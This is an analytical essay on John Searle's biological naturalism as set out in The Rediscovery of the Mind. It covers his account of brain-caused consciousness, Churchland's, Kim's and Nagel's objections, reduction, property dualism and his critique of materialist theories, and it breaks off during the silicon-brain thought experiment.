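# Biological Naturalism in John Searle's The Rediscovery of the Mind

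## What does Searle mean by saying that the brain causes consciousness?

Biological naturalism is the philosopher John Searle's theory of the relation between mind and body. The theory holds that processes in the brain cause consciousness, and that consciousness is itself a feature of the brain, as much a part of biology as digestion. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) was its first book-length statement. Searle offered the theory as a solution to the mind-body problem, the puzzle of how a damaged tooth can produce an ache, or how a decision, which seems to have no weight or shape, can raise an arm.

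Most answers to the puzzle are either dualist or materialist. Dualists hold that the mental and the physical are distinct. René Descartes, in the seventeenth century, thought they were two substances, one that thinks and one that takes up space. Property dualists accept only one kind of substance but hold that its mental properties are distinct from its physical ones. Materialists hold that everything is physical, so they try to show that mental states are physical or that they don't exist. Searle argues in chapter 1 that both camps mistakenly assume that if something is mental, it can't be physical.

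Searle uses "consciousness" to mean subjective states of sentience or awareness, which begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and stop under a general anaesthetic or at death. He counts dreams as a fainter form. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as beliefs and desires are. Some states have both properties, such as hearing a knock at the door, which is a conscious state about the knock. Others have only one. A pain, on Searle's view, is conscious without being about anything.

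Searle came to these questions through his work on language. He believed that words get their meaning from the intentionality of minds, so he needed a theory of mind to support his theory of language. In the book's introduction, he describes his dismay that the standard authors denied what he took to be plain facts, including that people have inner conscious states. He considered calling the book *What's Wrong with the Philosophy of Mind*, but used that title for the first chapter instead.

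That chapter opens with his solution, which is that neurophysiological processes in the brain cause mental phenomena and that mental phenomena are features of the brain. A dualist could accept the first claim alone, since brains might produce something non-physical, and many materialists could accept the second. Searle is unusual in asserting both, and most of his difficulties come from doing so. He had held this position for about a decade. The critical essay *Solving the Mind-Body Problem* describes diagrams in his earlier book *Intentionality* (1983) in which micro-level events both cause and "realise" macro-level events, meaning that the larger events take place in the smaller ones.

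### From atoms to conscious animals

In chapter 4 Searle argues from two theories that he regards as no longer optional for an educated person, the atomic theory of matter and the theory of evolution. According to atomic theory, large things such as raindrops, glaciers and babies are systems of particles, and causal relations among the particles distinguish one system from another. The behaviour of the small things explains many features of the large ones, and Searle thinks scientists now demand explanations of this form. He says that even if somebody could diagnose and cure diseases by watching the planets, nobody would accept the explanation as complete until they knew the underlying mechanism.

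Evolutionary biology also explains how certain systems came to exist. Organisms produce others like themselves, some variants survive better, and their traits spread. Here too there are two levels of explanation. Green plants turn their leaves towards the sun because plants that do so capture more light and leave more offspring. They also turn because auxin, a growth hormone, gathers unevenly in the plant. Some organisms evolved nerve cells, and some collections of nerve cells, namely brains, cause and sustain conscious states. Consciousness is therefore an evolved trait of certain animals, like photosynthesis in plants.

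The argument depends on its last step, the claim that nerve cells produce awareness, which neither atomic physics nor natural selection implies. Searle simply says that we know they do, though we do not know how. In *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, the philosopher Dallas Willard complains that Searle offers no transition from the general lesson to this particular claim. He adds that neither a brain's owner nor a surgeon finds consciousness in it by looking.

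Willard is right about the structure of the chapter, but he underrates the evidence that consciousness depends on the brain. Searle notes that neurophysiologists already explain differences between what cats and humans see by differences in their visual systems. He also notes that cocaine's action on synapses helps to explain the experiences it produces, and that larger doses have larger effects. Searle described the test he had in mind in a later review article, *Consciousness* (2000). Researchers first find the neural activity that accompanies consciousness. They then check whether removing it from a conscious subject ends consciousness, and whether inducing it in an unconscious subject restores consciousness. Scientists establish causes this way in other fields. A positive result would still leave open whether consciousness is a further product of the brain or a state of it, so Searle's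 second claim needs separate support.

Searle also suggests that consciousness lets animals discriminate more finely and act more flexibly than unconscious mechanisms could, though he denies that every inherited trait must have a survival benefit (no selection pressure explains his dog's passion for tennis balls). His evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, whose epileptic patients sometimes lost consciousness in the middle of an activity and carried on with it. One kept playing the piano, another walked home through busy streets, and a third kept driving but sometimes learned later that he had run red lights. Searle infers that the patients kept their habitual behavior but lost their flexibility. This inference is weaker than he allows, because a seizure disrupts a good deal of neural activity besides whatever sustains consciousness, and that disruption alone might explain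 why the driver ran red lights.

### The boiling pot

Searle uses a pot of water boiling on a stove to illustrate a feature that is both an effect of a system's parts and a property of the system. One explanation of the boiling is that somebody put the pot on the stove and turned on the heat. Searle calls this explanation "left-right", as if reading along a timeline, because it explains a later event by an earlier one, both on the everyday scale. Another explanation is that the water molecules are moving so fast that the pressure of their movement equals the pressure of the air outside. He calls this one "bottom-up" because it explains the boiling by what the molecules are doing while the water boils. Searle's own wording also mentions the burning fuel that gave the molecules their energy, but that is an earlier event, so only the motion belongs to the bottom-up explanation. The two explanations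 are compatible, since learning about the molecules gives no reason to conclude that lighting the stove made no difference.

Pain can be explained in the same two ways. When a man shuts his finger in a door and it hurts, an earlier event explains a later one. While it hurts, neurons fire in certain patterns in his thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and in other regions, and according to Searle this lower-level activity causes the pain. For a decision to raise an arm, the two directions of explanation, from earlier to later and from lower level to higher, form a square.

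| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level | A person decides to raise an arm | The arm goes up |
| Lower level | Neurons in the brain fire | Motor neurons release a transmitter, acetylcholine, and muscle fibres contract |

The earlier event in each row causes the later one. The lower-level process in each column causes the higher-level feature above it, with no delay. Searle's 1983 diagrams had this layout, and he used one to show the explosion in a car engine's cylinder.

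Searle uses liquidity and solidity to show that causation from parts to whole is ordinary. Liquidity is a higher-level feature of water, since no single molecule is liquid. In chapter 5 he distinguishes higher-level features that can be calculated from the parts and their arrangement, such as the weight of a stone, from those that can be explained only by how the parts interact. He calls the second kind "causally emergent". It includes liquidity, solidity and transparency, and he says consciousness is causally emergent in the same sense. He rejects a stronger kind of emergence, in which the whole gains causal powers that the interactions of its parts cannot explain, so he does not think that consciousness, once produced by the brain, acts independently of it.

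The comparison is good evidence that Searle's two claims are compatible. The behaviour of molecules explains the liquidity of water, yet liquidity is not something separate from the molecules, and nobody looks for a link between them. But the comparison leaves open whether consciousness is a feature of this kind. Colin McGinn, a British philosopher who holds that the solution to the mind-body problem lies beyond human understanding, thinks the analogy works against Searle, because we can see how molecules that slide over one another make up a liquid but can see nothing comparable in neurons. In *Searle on Mind and Brain*, he calls biological naturalism "at best a place-holder for a theory".

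Searle had already faced a version of this objection from Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued that once we know how the molecules behave, we cannot conceive of the water not being liquid, but we can always conceive of the neurons firing without any pain. In chapter 4, Searle answers that this difference may only reflect our ignorance of the brain, since life seemed just as mysterious before molecular biology. He adds that good explanations do not always show why something must be so. The inverse square law, for example, describes gravity without showing why bodies have to attract each other. The answer seems fair as far as it goes, but in giving it Searle also concedes that consciousness does not yet have the kind of explanation that makes the case of water so satisfying.

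### Can a brain cause one of its own features?

A cause is normally distinct from its effect and exists before it, as when a stone breaks a window. But if consciousness is a feature of the brain, it is unclear what it could mean to say that the brain's activity causes it.

Paul Churchland, a materialist philosopher and one of Searle's main targets, made this point in his 1994 review of the book for the London Review of Books. He argued that in every scientific example of what Searle calls micro-to-macro causation, the small-scale facts constitute the large-scale feature. Compressing a gas causes its temperature to rise, but the temperature consists in the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. Drawing energy out of a tray of water causes it to freeze, but the solidity of the ice consists in the stable bonds between its molecules. Churchland compared Searle to cookbook writers who explained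 that microwaves agitate the molecules in food, that the agitation creates friction, and that the friction creates heat, without grasping that the agitation is the heat. He suspected that Searle had likewise described what may be an identity as one thing producing another.

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher best known for his work on mental causation, made a related point in a 1995 article, translated into Portuguese as *Causação Mental no “Naturalismo Biológico” de Searle* (2014). Talk of causes suggests a mechanism, a delay, and often a chance to prevent the effect. None of this makes sense for the relation between the motion of molecules and the liquidity of the water they compose. Other philosophers therefore speak of "determination" or "supervenience", which means that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower. Kim wondered why Searle insisted on calling the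 relation causation.

Searle gives only a thin reason for saying that the brain causes consciousness rather than constitutes it. In chapter 5 he says that neural events really do cause mental ones, whereas the features that make an act good constitute its goodness. This asserts the distinction without showing which side consciousness falls on, and liquidity, his favourite example, looks more like the ethical case. He has a better reply about heat. Scientists could identify heat with molecular motion, he argues, because they redefined "heat" to leave out the way it feels, and the feeling remained in the world as an effect. A reader, William Dowling, defended him similarly on the letters page, pointing out that the sensation of heat in someone's hand is not the energy of the molecules in the stove. Churchland had already answered this in his review, where he wrote that physicists leave the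 sensation out of their theory of heat because explaining it would also take a theory of the brain. The reply also doesn't apply to liquidity or solidity, which are not sensations.

Churchland therefore seems to be right about the examples. It does not follow that pains are identical with neural activity, since past identities only give a reason to expect another, and Churchland himself leaves the question to neuroscience. But Searle cannot use liquid water as a clear case of parts causing a feature of the whole if he means "causing" in the sense in which a stone causes a window to break. He can mean something weaker, that the activity of the parts is sufficient for the feature and fully explains it. His later writings suggest this weaker sense. In the 2000 article, he denies that consciousness is like a fluid that the brain gives off and calls it "a state that the brain is in". But he never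 gave up the word "cause", and in *Why I am not a property dualist* (Searle 2012) he still describes bottom-up causation as common in nature.

### What is left for a decision to do?

Kim's main objection concerns the effects of consciousness. Philosophers call it the exclusion argument, and for the raised arm it has four premises:

1. The conscious decision causes the arm to rise.
2. The arm's rising has a sufficient physical cause, namely the firing of neurons and what follows from it.
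3. The decision is not identical with any of that neural activity.
4. Arms do not regularly rise from two separate sufficient causes at once, in the way that a man may die of two bullets that strike him together.

These claims cannot all be true. If the neurons suffice, the decision is something distinct from them, and there is no double causation, then the decision is an epiphenomenon, an effect with no effects of its own, like the noise of an engine.

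Searle has reason to accept each premise. He says in Chapter 1 that mental states play a real causal role in behaviour, which commits him to the first. The second fits his rejection of adventurous emergence. The third appears to follow from his view that consciousness is irreducible, because a description of neurons alone leaves out how a pain feels. On the fourth, Kim finds systematic double causation very peculiar, and it would arise even inside the mind. If one thought causes another, then on Searle's account a neural process also causes the second thought from below, so every thought caused by another thought has two sufficient causes. If the decision instead acts downwards on the body as an additional cause, biologists could not even in principle explain bodily movement in biological terms without mentioning minds. Kim observes that Searle lists no kind of explanation that runs from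 the macro-level down to the micro-level, although a decision that moves muscles seems to require one.

In the 1992 book, Searle answers an earlier paper of Kim's with an analogy. The solidity of a piston depends entirely on its molecules, but nobody infers that solidity has no effect in the engine. Likewise, a back pain depends entirely on neurons and still has effects. In later writings, he makes the underlying thought explicit: there is one causal system with two levels of description. One can describe the raising of an arm in terms of a conscious intention or in terms of neurons and acetylcholine, just as one can describe an engine in terms of pistons or of burning hydrocarbons. Adding up the causes at both levels would count the same causes twice.

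This account is convincing for pistons because a piston's solidity *consists in* the behaviour of its molecules, so the two do not compete as causes. The reply carries over to decisions if this particular decision is the same event as this particular episode in the brain, described differently. Philosophers call this claim token identity, because it concerns single events and allows the same kind of decision to occur in brains that differ in detail. It removes the third premise. A defender of Searle might instead say only that the neural activity constitutes the decision, and that the two are therefore too closely related to count as separate causes. The fourth premise would then not apply to them.

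Neither option fits well with the first claim of biological naturalism. Nothing causes itself, and a thing's constitution is not an earlier or separate cause of it. Suppose instead that the neurons produce the decision as a distinct effect and also set off the movement of the arm. The decision would then not cause the movement, just as a falling barometer does not cause a storm when low pressure produces both. So the reply to Kim needs the same relation that Churchland accused Searle of misdescribing. Tárik de Athayde Prata, in *Irredutibilidade ontológica versus identidade*, concludes that Searle's treatment of causal powers leads him both to assert and to deny that consciousness is identical with brain processes.

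The appeal to two levels of description therefore needs an identity claim or something very close to one. Searle could make that claim and give up the literal sense of "cause", and he would lose little by doing so in the case of water. He has a motive for resisting this move in the case of consciousness, and Kim sympathizes with it. Kim grants that reductionists offer the simplest account of how minds move bodies, but they seem to some people to eliminate the mind in the process of explaining it.

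## How can consciousness be subjective and irreducible yet part of nature?

Searle resists equating a pain with the firing of neurons because he thinks a description of the neurons leaves out how the pain feels. He also insists that pains are ordinary biological facts, which scientists can study as they study digestion. To hold both views, he has to explain in what sense a pain is subjective and how something irreducible can still be part of nature.

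### Two senses of "subjective"

In chapter 4, Searle compares three statements. The truth of "Van Gogh is a better artist than Matisse" depends on the attitudes of the people who make or hear the judgement, so it is epistemically subjective, meaning subjective as a matter of knowledge. "Matisse lived in Nice during the year 1917" is epistemically objective, because nobody's feelings about Matisse affect where he lived. "I now have a pain in my lower back" is epistemically objective too, because the speaker either has the pain or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks about it. But the pain itself exists only while somebody feels it, so it is ontologically subjective, meaning subjective in its existence. Mountains and molecules are ontologically objective, because they would exist even if nobody experienced anything.

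Searle says a pain belongs to someone in a stronger sense than a leg does, because surgeons can transplant a leg but not a pain. Another patient might have exactly the same kind of pain, but it would be a separate pain.

The distinction answers a common argument that science is objective, consciousness is subjective, and so there can be no science of consciousness. Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, replies that the argument confuses the two senses of these words. Scientists need epistemic objectivity because they look for truths that do not depend on their preferences, but they can have it about things that exist only in experience. He points out elsewhere that neurology textbooks already discuss the causes and treatment of pain and anxiety. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1993 and doubted much of Searle's theory, found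 this distinction "entirely convincing, and very important".

The distinction defeats the argument, but it does not explain how a scientist could find out whether somebody else's back hurts. A claim can be true regardless of opinion and still be impossible to check. Searle accepts in chapter 3 that observers do not have equal access to every fact. Some animals navigate by detecting the earth's magnetic field, and no standard test reveals what, if anything, this feels like to them. So he also needs an account of indirect evidence.

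### Evidence about other minds

Searle is certain that his dog is conscious. He says he relies on more than the dog's behaviour, because he can also see that the behaviour has causes like those of his own. The dog's skin reacts when somebody pinches it, and its ears react when somebody shouts. He applies the rule "same causes-same effects" and the looser rule that similar causes have similar effects. He has no idea whether fleas, crabs and snails are conscious, and he leaves that question to neurophysiologists.

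In Chapter 3, Searle imagines how researchers might find evidence of consciousness in other animals. They isolate a neural factor, x, in human beings. Whenever they remove x, the person loses consciousness, and whenever they restore it, consciousness returns. They also find x in monkeys, dogs and other animals that seem clearly conscious, but never in amoebae, which seem clearly not to be. They could then use x to settle doubtful cases. If snakes had x and mites lacked it, they could reasonably infer that snakes are conscious and that mites behave through tropisms, which are automatic responses to stimuli such as light. Anyone could check this evidence without observing a snake's experience.

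The inference about snakes is stronger than the one about mites. Searle expects consciousness to have a great variety of neural bases, and he admits that his rule gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for consciousness. He cannot even prove that his fountain pen is unconscious. A mite without x might therefore be conscious through some other mechanism. Researchers would also have to rely on ordinary signs, such as what people do and later report, to decide when a human subject had lost consciousness.

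Searle applies the same rule to an old puzzle about colour. Philosophers say that, for all anyone knows, some people experience red where others experience green, although everyone uses the words alike. Searle treats this as a hypothesis about the visual system. If some people turned out to have their red and green receptors reversed, scientists would have evidence that their experiences differed. If everyone with normal colour vision has the same pathways, there is solid evidence that things look the same to them. A sceptic will object that this assumes the same neural causes produce the same experience in different people, which is the very point in dispute. Searle has no proof of it, but scientists assume similar regularities about everything else they study, and it is hard to see why they should need special justification here.

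Searle later turned the thought experiment into a research programme. His 2000 review article adds a third step. After researchers find a neural correlate and test whether it is a cause, they need a theory, ideally a set of laws, that states the causal relations. His model is Semmelweis, who worked in Vienna in the 1840s. Semmelweis found that women in hospital had an unusually high rate of puerperal fever, a deadly illness after childbirth, when they were examined by medical students who had come straight from the autopsy room without washing their hands. He made the young doctors wash in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell sharply. He had a correlation and a causal test, but he did not yet have the germ theory of disease to explain them.

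Searle thought that the study of consciousness was in its "early Semmelweis phase", and even the first step was proving difficult. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had tentatively suggested that consciousness goes with neurons firing about 40 times a second in circuits between the thalamus and two layers of the cortex. Even if such a proposal passed the causal test, the result would hold only for a living brain at a suitable temperature and level of activity. Scans had not identified the right activity either. They can show which regions become active when a conscious person looks at or remembers something, but this does not isolate the difference between being conscious and unconscious.

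### Causal and ontological reduction

If the programme succeeded, scientists would have laws connecting neurons with experience. Searle thinks these would reduce consciousness in one sense but not in another. He explains the difference in chapter 5, which Bedau and Humphreys reprinted in their anthology *Emergence* (2007).

The chapter lists five kinds of reduction. One holds between theories, as when physicists derive the gas laws from statistical thermodynamics. Another holds between words, so that statements about the average plumber in Berkeley translate into statements about individual plumbers. An ontological reduction shows that one thing is nothing but another, as genes are nothing but DNA. Searle counts ontological reductions of objects and of properties as two separate kinds. A causal reduction shows that underlying processes fully explain a thing's existence and powers. For example,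 the vibration of molecules in a lattice explains why a solid object resists pressure and keeps other objects out.

Searle holds that consciousness is causally reducible to brain processes but ontologically irreducible. The first claim fits his view that consciousness is causally emergent, or "emergent1", as liquidity is. He rejects a stronger kind of emergence, "emergent2", in which the brain would produce consciousness but consciousness would then act independently of it. He doubts that anything is emergent2, because causation is transitive. If neurons cause a decision and the decision causes a movement, the neurons cause the movement too.

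For the second claim he relies on an argument that he finds in Nagel, Saul Kripke and Frank Jackson. Of the facts that make it true that someone is in pain, the most important is that the person has a certain unpleasant sensation. The firing of neurons causes the sensation, but a description of the firing does not convey it. In Jackson's version, someone who had never felt pain could know all its neurophysiology without knowing what pain was. In Kripke's version, an identity between pain and a neural state would have to hold in every possible situation, and it does not. Searle calls the argument "ludicrously simple and quite decisive". Endorsing Kripke's version makes it harder for him to accept the identity that his answer to Kim seemed to need.

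### Heat and pain

Searle says that in the history of science, causal reductions have usually led to ontological ones. People once identified heat by how it feels. Physicists then discovered that moving molecules cause this feeling, along with other effects such as increases in pressure. They redefined heat as the kinetic energy of the molecules and treated the feeling of warmth as one of heat's effects. Under this definition, heat is nothing but molecular motion and would remain even if all experience disappeared.

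Searle argues that the redefinition added no facts. Someone who already knew about the molecules, the nerve endings and the feeling would learn nothing from it. He makes the same point about measles in the 1998 article. Doctors can say that a virus causes the symptoms that make up the disease, or that the virus is the disease and causes the symptoms. They describe the same situation either way.

Pain involves both firing neurons and an experience of pain, just as heat in a room involves both moving molecules and an experience of warmth. Scientists could redefine "pain" as the neural activity that causes the experience, and they would then have reduced pain just as they reduced heat. But this would leave out the experience, as the reduction of heat left out felt warmth, and the experience is what people want the word "pain" for. Physicists can separate the appearance of heat from its reality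 and keep the reality, but in the case of consciousness, Searle says, "the appearance is the reality". He means that if it seems to someone that he is conscious, then he is. People can still be wrong about their experiences, and Searle gives phantom limb pain as an example.

Searle concludes that the irreducibility of consciousness is a trivial result of how we define things. It has no deep consequences for the scientific world view, because it doesn't reflect any difference in the structure of reality.

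Searle's argument is partly persuasive. Nobody thinks the theory of heat fails because it leaves out felt warmth, so it need not be a problem that pain can't be reduced in the same way. But the reductions of heat, colour and sound each worked by moving an experience out of physics and into the mind, where it remains unreduced. Searle grants this when he restates his point from the dualist's side, in words a dualist could use. He says that scientists did not eliminate the subjective part of red, but only stopped calling it "red".

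Searle's claim that the irreducibility of consciousness is trivial is also hard to reconcile with the argument he took from Nagel, Kripke and Jackson. There he insisted that the issue was what features exist, and that the first-person features of pain differ from the third-person features of neurons. If they differ, the difference does not depend on how we define "pain". Our definitions explain why we are unwilling to say that pain is nothing but neural activity, but not why a full description of that activity omits something real.

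In *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997), Corbin Collins similarly argues that Searle equivocates, because irreducibility looks trivial only once he has changed what philosophers ordinarily mean by "reduction". This seems right, since a philosopher who asks whether pain reduces to neural activity wants to know whether pain is anything more than that activity, and a new definition does not settle the question. Collins also argues that Searle's theory is reductionist in the ordinary sense and so fails to accommodate subjectivity. That conclusion is less secure because, although it fits what Searle says about causal powers, he explicitly denies that consciousness is nothing but the firing of neurons.

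### The charge of property dualism

Nagel thought that Searle had stated an essentially dualist position in "language that expresses a strong aversion to dualism". In The New York Review of Books, he asked what it could mean to call an irreducibly subjective feature of the brain physical, when ontological objectivity is one of the defining conditions of the physical. Searle had quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that "physical" is simply what people call a thing once they understand it. Nagel replied that if the word is only an honorific, it is unclear what Searle is asserting when he calls consciousness physical and rejects property dualism.

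Nagel thought that treating consciousness as a subjective property of the brain was the right first step, but he was not defending materialism. He preferred a dual aspect theory, on which mental phenomena are the subjective aspects of states that also have a physical description, though he claimed only that it was somewhat less unacceptable than its rivals.

Searle gave his fullest answer in *Why I Am Not a Property Dualist* (first published in 2002; Portuguese translation, *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades*, 2014), where he acknowledges that to many people his view "looks a lot like property dualism". He describes property dualists as dividing all of empirical reality into two exclusive categories, the mental and the physical. Searle rejects this division, saying that people sort things according to their interests and that there is no sensible answer to how many basic categories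 exist. He asks whether points scored in a football game, or election results in Florida, are mental or physical.

Searle also denies that irreducibility makes consciousness something "over and above" the brain. Since consciousness is causally reducible, it has no powers beyond those of the neurons, and it is a condition that the system of neurons can be in. He thinks property dualists picture consciousness as sitting on the brain like icing on a cake, though nobody talks about the brain's weight or shape that way. An extra item of this sort would be a separate thing, not a property, so he accuses property dualists of sliding back towards Descartes's two substances.

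Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, answers that the remaining disagreement between Searle and property dualists is verbal. When property dualists call consciousness distinct from the brain's neurobiology, they mean only that consciousness is neither identical nor ontologically reducible to that neurobiology, and Searle agrees. Property dualists can also agree with him that neurons cause consciousness, and some already regard it as a natural property that could not exist without a brain. If Searle wants to use "physical" for everything natural, Sepetyi says, the dualist can invent another word, such as "schmysical", for what goes on in tables and chairs, and maintain that consciousness is not schmysical.

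Searle's reply succeeds against a property dualist who thinks that consciousness has causal powers of its own, or who treats it as a kind of vapour. The football example helps him less. It shows that not everything fits neatly under "mental" or "physical", but his own distinction between what exists only in experience and what exists without it does not depend on anybody's interests. In the book he says that it marks "different categories of empirical reality", and Nagel quotes the phrase against him. A moderate property dualist needs little more than this. For Searle to differ from such a dualist in substance, neurons must be related to experience much as molecules are to liquidity, where there is nothing to add once the lower-level facts are given.

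### Nagel's objection from necessity

Nagel argues that we can see why moving molecules have to make water liquid, but nothing we know about neurons shows why their firing has to cause pain. Besides his replies about gravity and our ignorance of the brain, Searle tries in chapter 4 to explain why we wouldn't be able to see such a necessity even if it existed.

Searle denies that introspection is a kind of inner observation. When a man looks at a boat, his seeing is distinct from the boat, but when he attends to his own pain, Searle thinks, he cannot separate the observing from what he observes. We can picture both molecules and liquid water from the outside, and so picture how one necessitates the other, but we cannot step outside our own consciousness to picture its relation to neurons. The apparent lack of necessity in that relation may therefore be a limit on what we can conceive rather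 than a gap in nature. If solidity were conscious, Searle suggests, it would find it mysterious that vibrating molecules caused it. A god or a machine that could detect causal necessity directly would see no difference between the way molecules necessitate liquidity and the way neurons necessitate consciousness.

William Robinson rejects this argument in *Searle and Subjectivity* (2004). He accepts that we do not observe our own experiences, but he denies that understanding requires observation. Nobody observes water molecules, yet people understand liquidity because they know that a thing tends to flow if its parts slide past one another easily. Physicists likewise explain protons by quarks and observe neither. We know what pains are and a good deal about neurons, yet we cannot invent even a fanciful story in which the firing of neurons makes pain inevitable. The difficulty of picturing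 consciousness from outside does not explain this failure.

Robinson is also unconvinced by the comparison with gravity. If the link between neurons and pain is a basic fact like gravity, he says, we shall have to add it to the four recognised physical forces, which would bring Searle closer to dualism than he wants to be. Searle's example of a man with his foot caught in a punch press is no more convincing. Nobody can seriously imagine the man feeling no pain, but being certain that an injury hurts is different from understanding how neurons produce the pain.

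Given these criticisms, the appeal to ignorance can still serve as a prediction, but not as an argument. In 1998, Searle called Nagel's problem the most challenging of those he discussed. He conceded that on present scientific assumptions it is not clear how brain processes could cause consciousness, but answered that we know they do. He guessed that a general theory would remove the mystery, much as understanding the heart lets us see why its contractions must push blood through the arteries. Nagel did not dispute the causal claim. He agreed that experience evidently depends on neurons, and even that our powers of conception are part of the problem. But he concluded that we do not yet really understand what it means to say that a mental state *is* a state of the brain.

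The factor-x experiment could not settle this dispute. A property dualist who believes that the brain produces consciousness by a basic law of nature would also expect a person to lose consciousness without x and regain it with x. The theory that Searle hopes for as the third step of his programme could help settle it if it showed why the neural facts could not have existed without the experience, rather than just listing laws that connect the two. Searle leaves room for such a result in Chapter 5, where he says that nobody can rule out an intellectual revolution that brings a new conception of reduction under which consciousness would be reducible.

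## Why does Searle reject materialism and eliminativism?

Although critics suspect Searle of dualism, he spends most of his first three chapters attacking materialists. Most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists were materialists when he wrote, and he thinks they kept Descartes's worst assumption while rejecting his conclusion.

### A shared assumption

Searle uses the term "conceptual dualism" for the assumption that "mental" implies "not physical" and "physical" implies "not mental". A dualist who accepts it concludes that the world contains both kinds of thing. A materialist who accepts it, and who also believes that everything is physical, has to get rid of the mental, either by redefining words such as "pain" so that they no longer refer to anything subjective or by denying that they refer to anything at all. In chapter 1 Searle therefore describes materialism as a form of dualism.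 He even calls it "the finest flower of dualism", because he thinks that anyone who takes Descartes's categories seriously will eventually be forced into materialism.

Searle adds that the categories of mental and physical are out of date. Descartes thought matter had to take up space, but physicists now treat electrons as points of mass and energy, so electrons would not count as physical by his definition. Searle also blames philosophers' habit of asking when an observer would attribute a belief to somebody, instead of what a belief is, because they want an objective science of the mind. Everyone can check the answer to the first question, but it concerns the evidence for beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

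Searle's diagnosis does not obviously fit every materialist. Someone who says that pain is a brain state is calling something mental physical, which conceptual dualism rules out. Searle argues from the way such materialists wrote that they accept conceptual dualism anyway. J. J. C. Smart, who defended the identity of mind and brain, tried to describe experiences in "topic-neutral" words that left open whether they were mental. He would report an orange after-image as something going on in him like what goes on when he sees an orange. Searle remarks that nobody feels the urge to describe digestion like this. This is a good observation about Smart, but it shows only that he wanted to avoid mental properties, and he may have had reasons other than conceptual dualism.

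More than twenty years after *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle still wrote in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (2014) that dualists and materialists both deny that consciousness is part of the physical world. Other philosophers doubt that dropping the old categories solves anything. According to *Searle, Materialism, and the Mind-Body Problem*, the positions he adopts after dropping them look either incoherent or much like property dualism.

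### Four theories and one complaint

In chapter 2, Searle argues that materialists repeated the same mistake for half a century. Someone proposes a theory, critics raise technical objections, and materialists propose a new theory to answer them. He thinks there is always a simpler objection behind the technical ones, which is that the theory leaves out the mind.

| Theory | What a mental state is | A technical objection | What Searle finds missing |
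|---|---|---|---|
| Logical behaviourism | A disposition to behave in certain ways | Nobody can define beliefs without mentioning desires | Any inner experience |
| Type identity | A kind of brain state | Creatures with different brains might share a belief | The felt side of pain, unless it returns as a mental property |
| Token identity | A particular event in a particular brain | Two different brain events need something in common to be the same belief | The same as for type identity |
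| Functionalism | Whatever state has the right causes and effects | It does not explain how different materials come to play the same causal role | How things look and feel |

Logical behaviourists held that saying John believes it is going to rain means that he is disposed to close the windows, put the garden tools away and carry an umbrella. But John will close the windows only if he wants to keep the rain out, so the definition of his belief has to mention a desire, and a definition of the desire would have to mention beliefs. Behaviourists also had trouble saying that the belief *causes* John to close the windows, since they had defined it as a disposition to do so. Searle thinks they were always more embarrassed by the plain objection that mental states and behaviour can occur without each other. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, pointed out that a superb actor could imitate someone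 in agony without feeling anything, while a "super-Spartan" could be in agony and give no sign of it.

Type identity theorists proposed, as a scientific discovery rather than a definition, that pains are states of the nervous system, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Some critics objected that a pain may be in the toe while the neural activity runs all the way to the thalamus. The theorists answered that the *experience* of the pain is in the brain, and Searle agrees. It was harder for them to explain how different brains could have the same type of mental state. It seems too much to expect that everyone who believes Denver is the capital of Colorado has the same arrangement of neurons, let alone that every species that feels pain has neurons like ours.

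Token identity, which Searle's answer to Kim seemed to need, allows for this variety. But its defenders had to explain what makes two different neural events the same belief. They were trying to do without mental features, so they could not say that the events shared one. Instead, they appealed to what the events do.

This led to functionalism. On this view, a belief that it is about to rain is whatever state the sight of gathering clouds causes and which, together with a desire to keep the rain out, causes someone to close the windows. Functionalists can accept the circle of beliefs and desires that troubled the behaviourists because they define all the states together. They use a device called a Ramsey sentence, which replaces the word for a mental state with a variable:

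∃x (John has x, and his perception that p causes x, and x together with his desire that q causes action a)

Here ∃x means "there is something, x, such that". Further sentences replace "perception" and "desire" in the same way, until no mental words remain. Since the definition does not mention neurons, even a system of beer cans could have beliefs if its parts affected one another in the right way. Ned Block, another American philosopher, objected that the whole population of China might imitate the causal pattern of a brain in pain, but the population as a whole would feel nothing. Critics also used the puzzle about reversed red and green, in which people with either kind of experience would sort coloured pencils identically.

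Searle finds the same pattern in attempts to explain intentionality by causal relations between people and things. If the concept "horse" means whatever causes people to apply it, and cows sometimes cause people to apply it by mistake, then it seems to mean "horse or cow". Even if someone solved this problem, he says, a system could have all the right causal relations to water and wetness without believing that water is wet.

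Searle's objection that materialism leaves out the mind is convincing against behaviourism, but the identity theory is harder to dismiss. Searle argues that if the painfulness of a pain is a subjective feature of a brain event, the identity theorist is still committed to mental properties and is therefore a property dualist. If it is not, he says, the theory leaves out the pain. But an identity theorist can say that painfulness is both subjective and physical, and that "pain" and the neuroscientist's term refer to the same property in different ways. Searle can hardly reply that nothing subjective is physical, because he wants everyone to give up that assumption. He also argues that intentionality cannot reduce to something else because it would then *be* something else, but the same reasoning would imply that heat could not be the motion of molecules.

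### Replacing a brain with silicon

To show that mental states and behaviour can come apart, Searle describes a thought experiment in chapter 3 that he had already used in 1982. A patient is going blind because his brain is deteriorating. Doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex, and to everyone's amazement he can see again. The deterioration continues, and the doctors keep adding chips until nothing else is left and he can hear them rattling when he shakes his head. Searle imagines three outcomes:

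- The patient's mental life and his behaviour both continue as before. The chips have reproduced the brain's power to cause consciousness as well as its control of the body.
- His behaviour stays the same while his consciousness shrinks to nothing. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees something red.
- His mental life continues while he gradually becomes paralysed. He hears the doctors say that he is brain dead and cannot tell them they are wrong.

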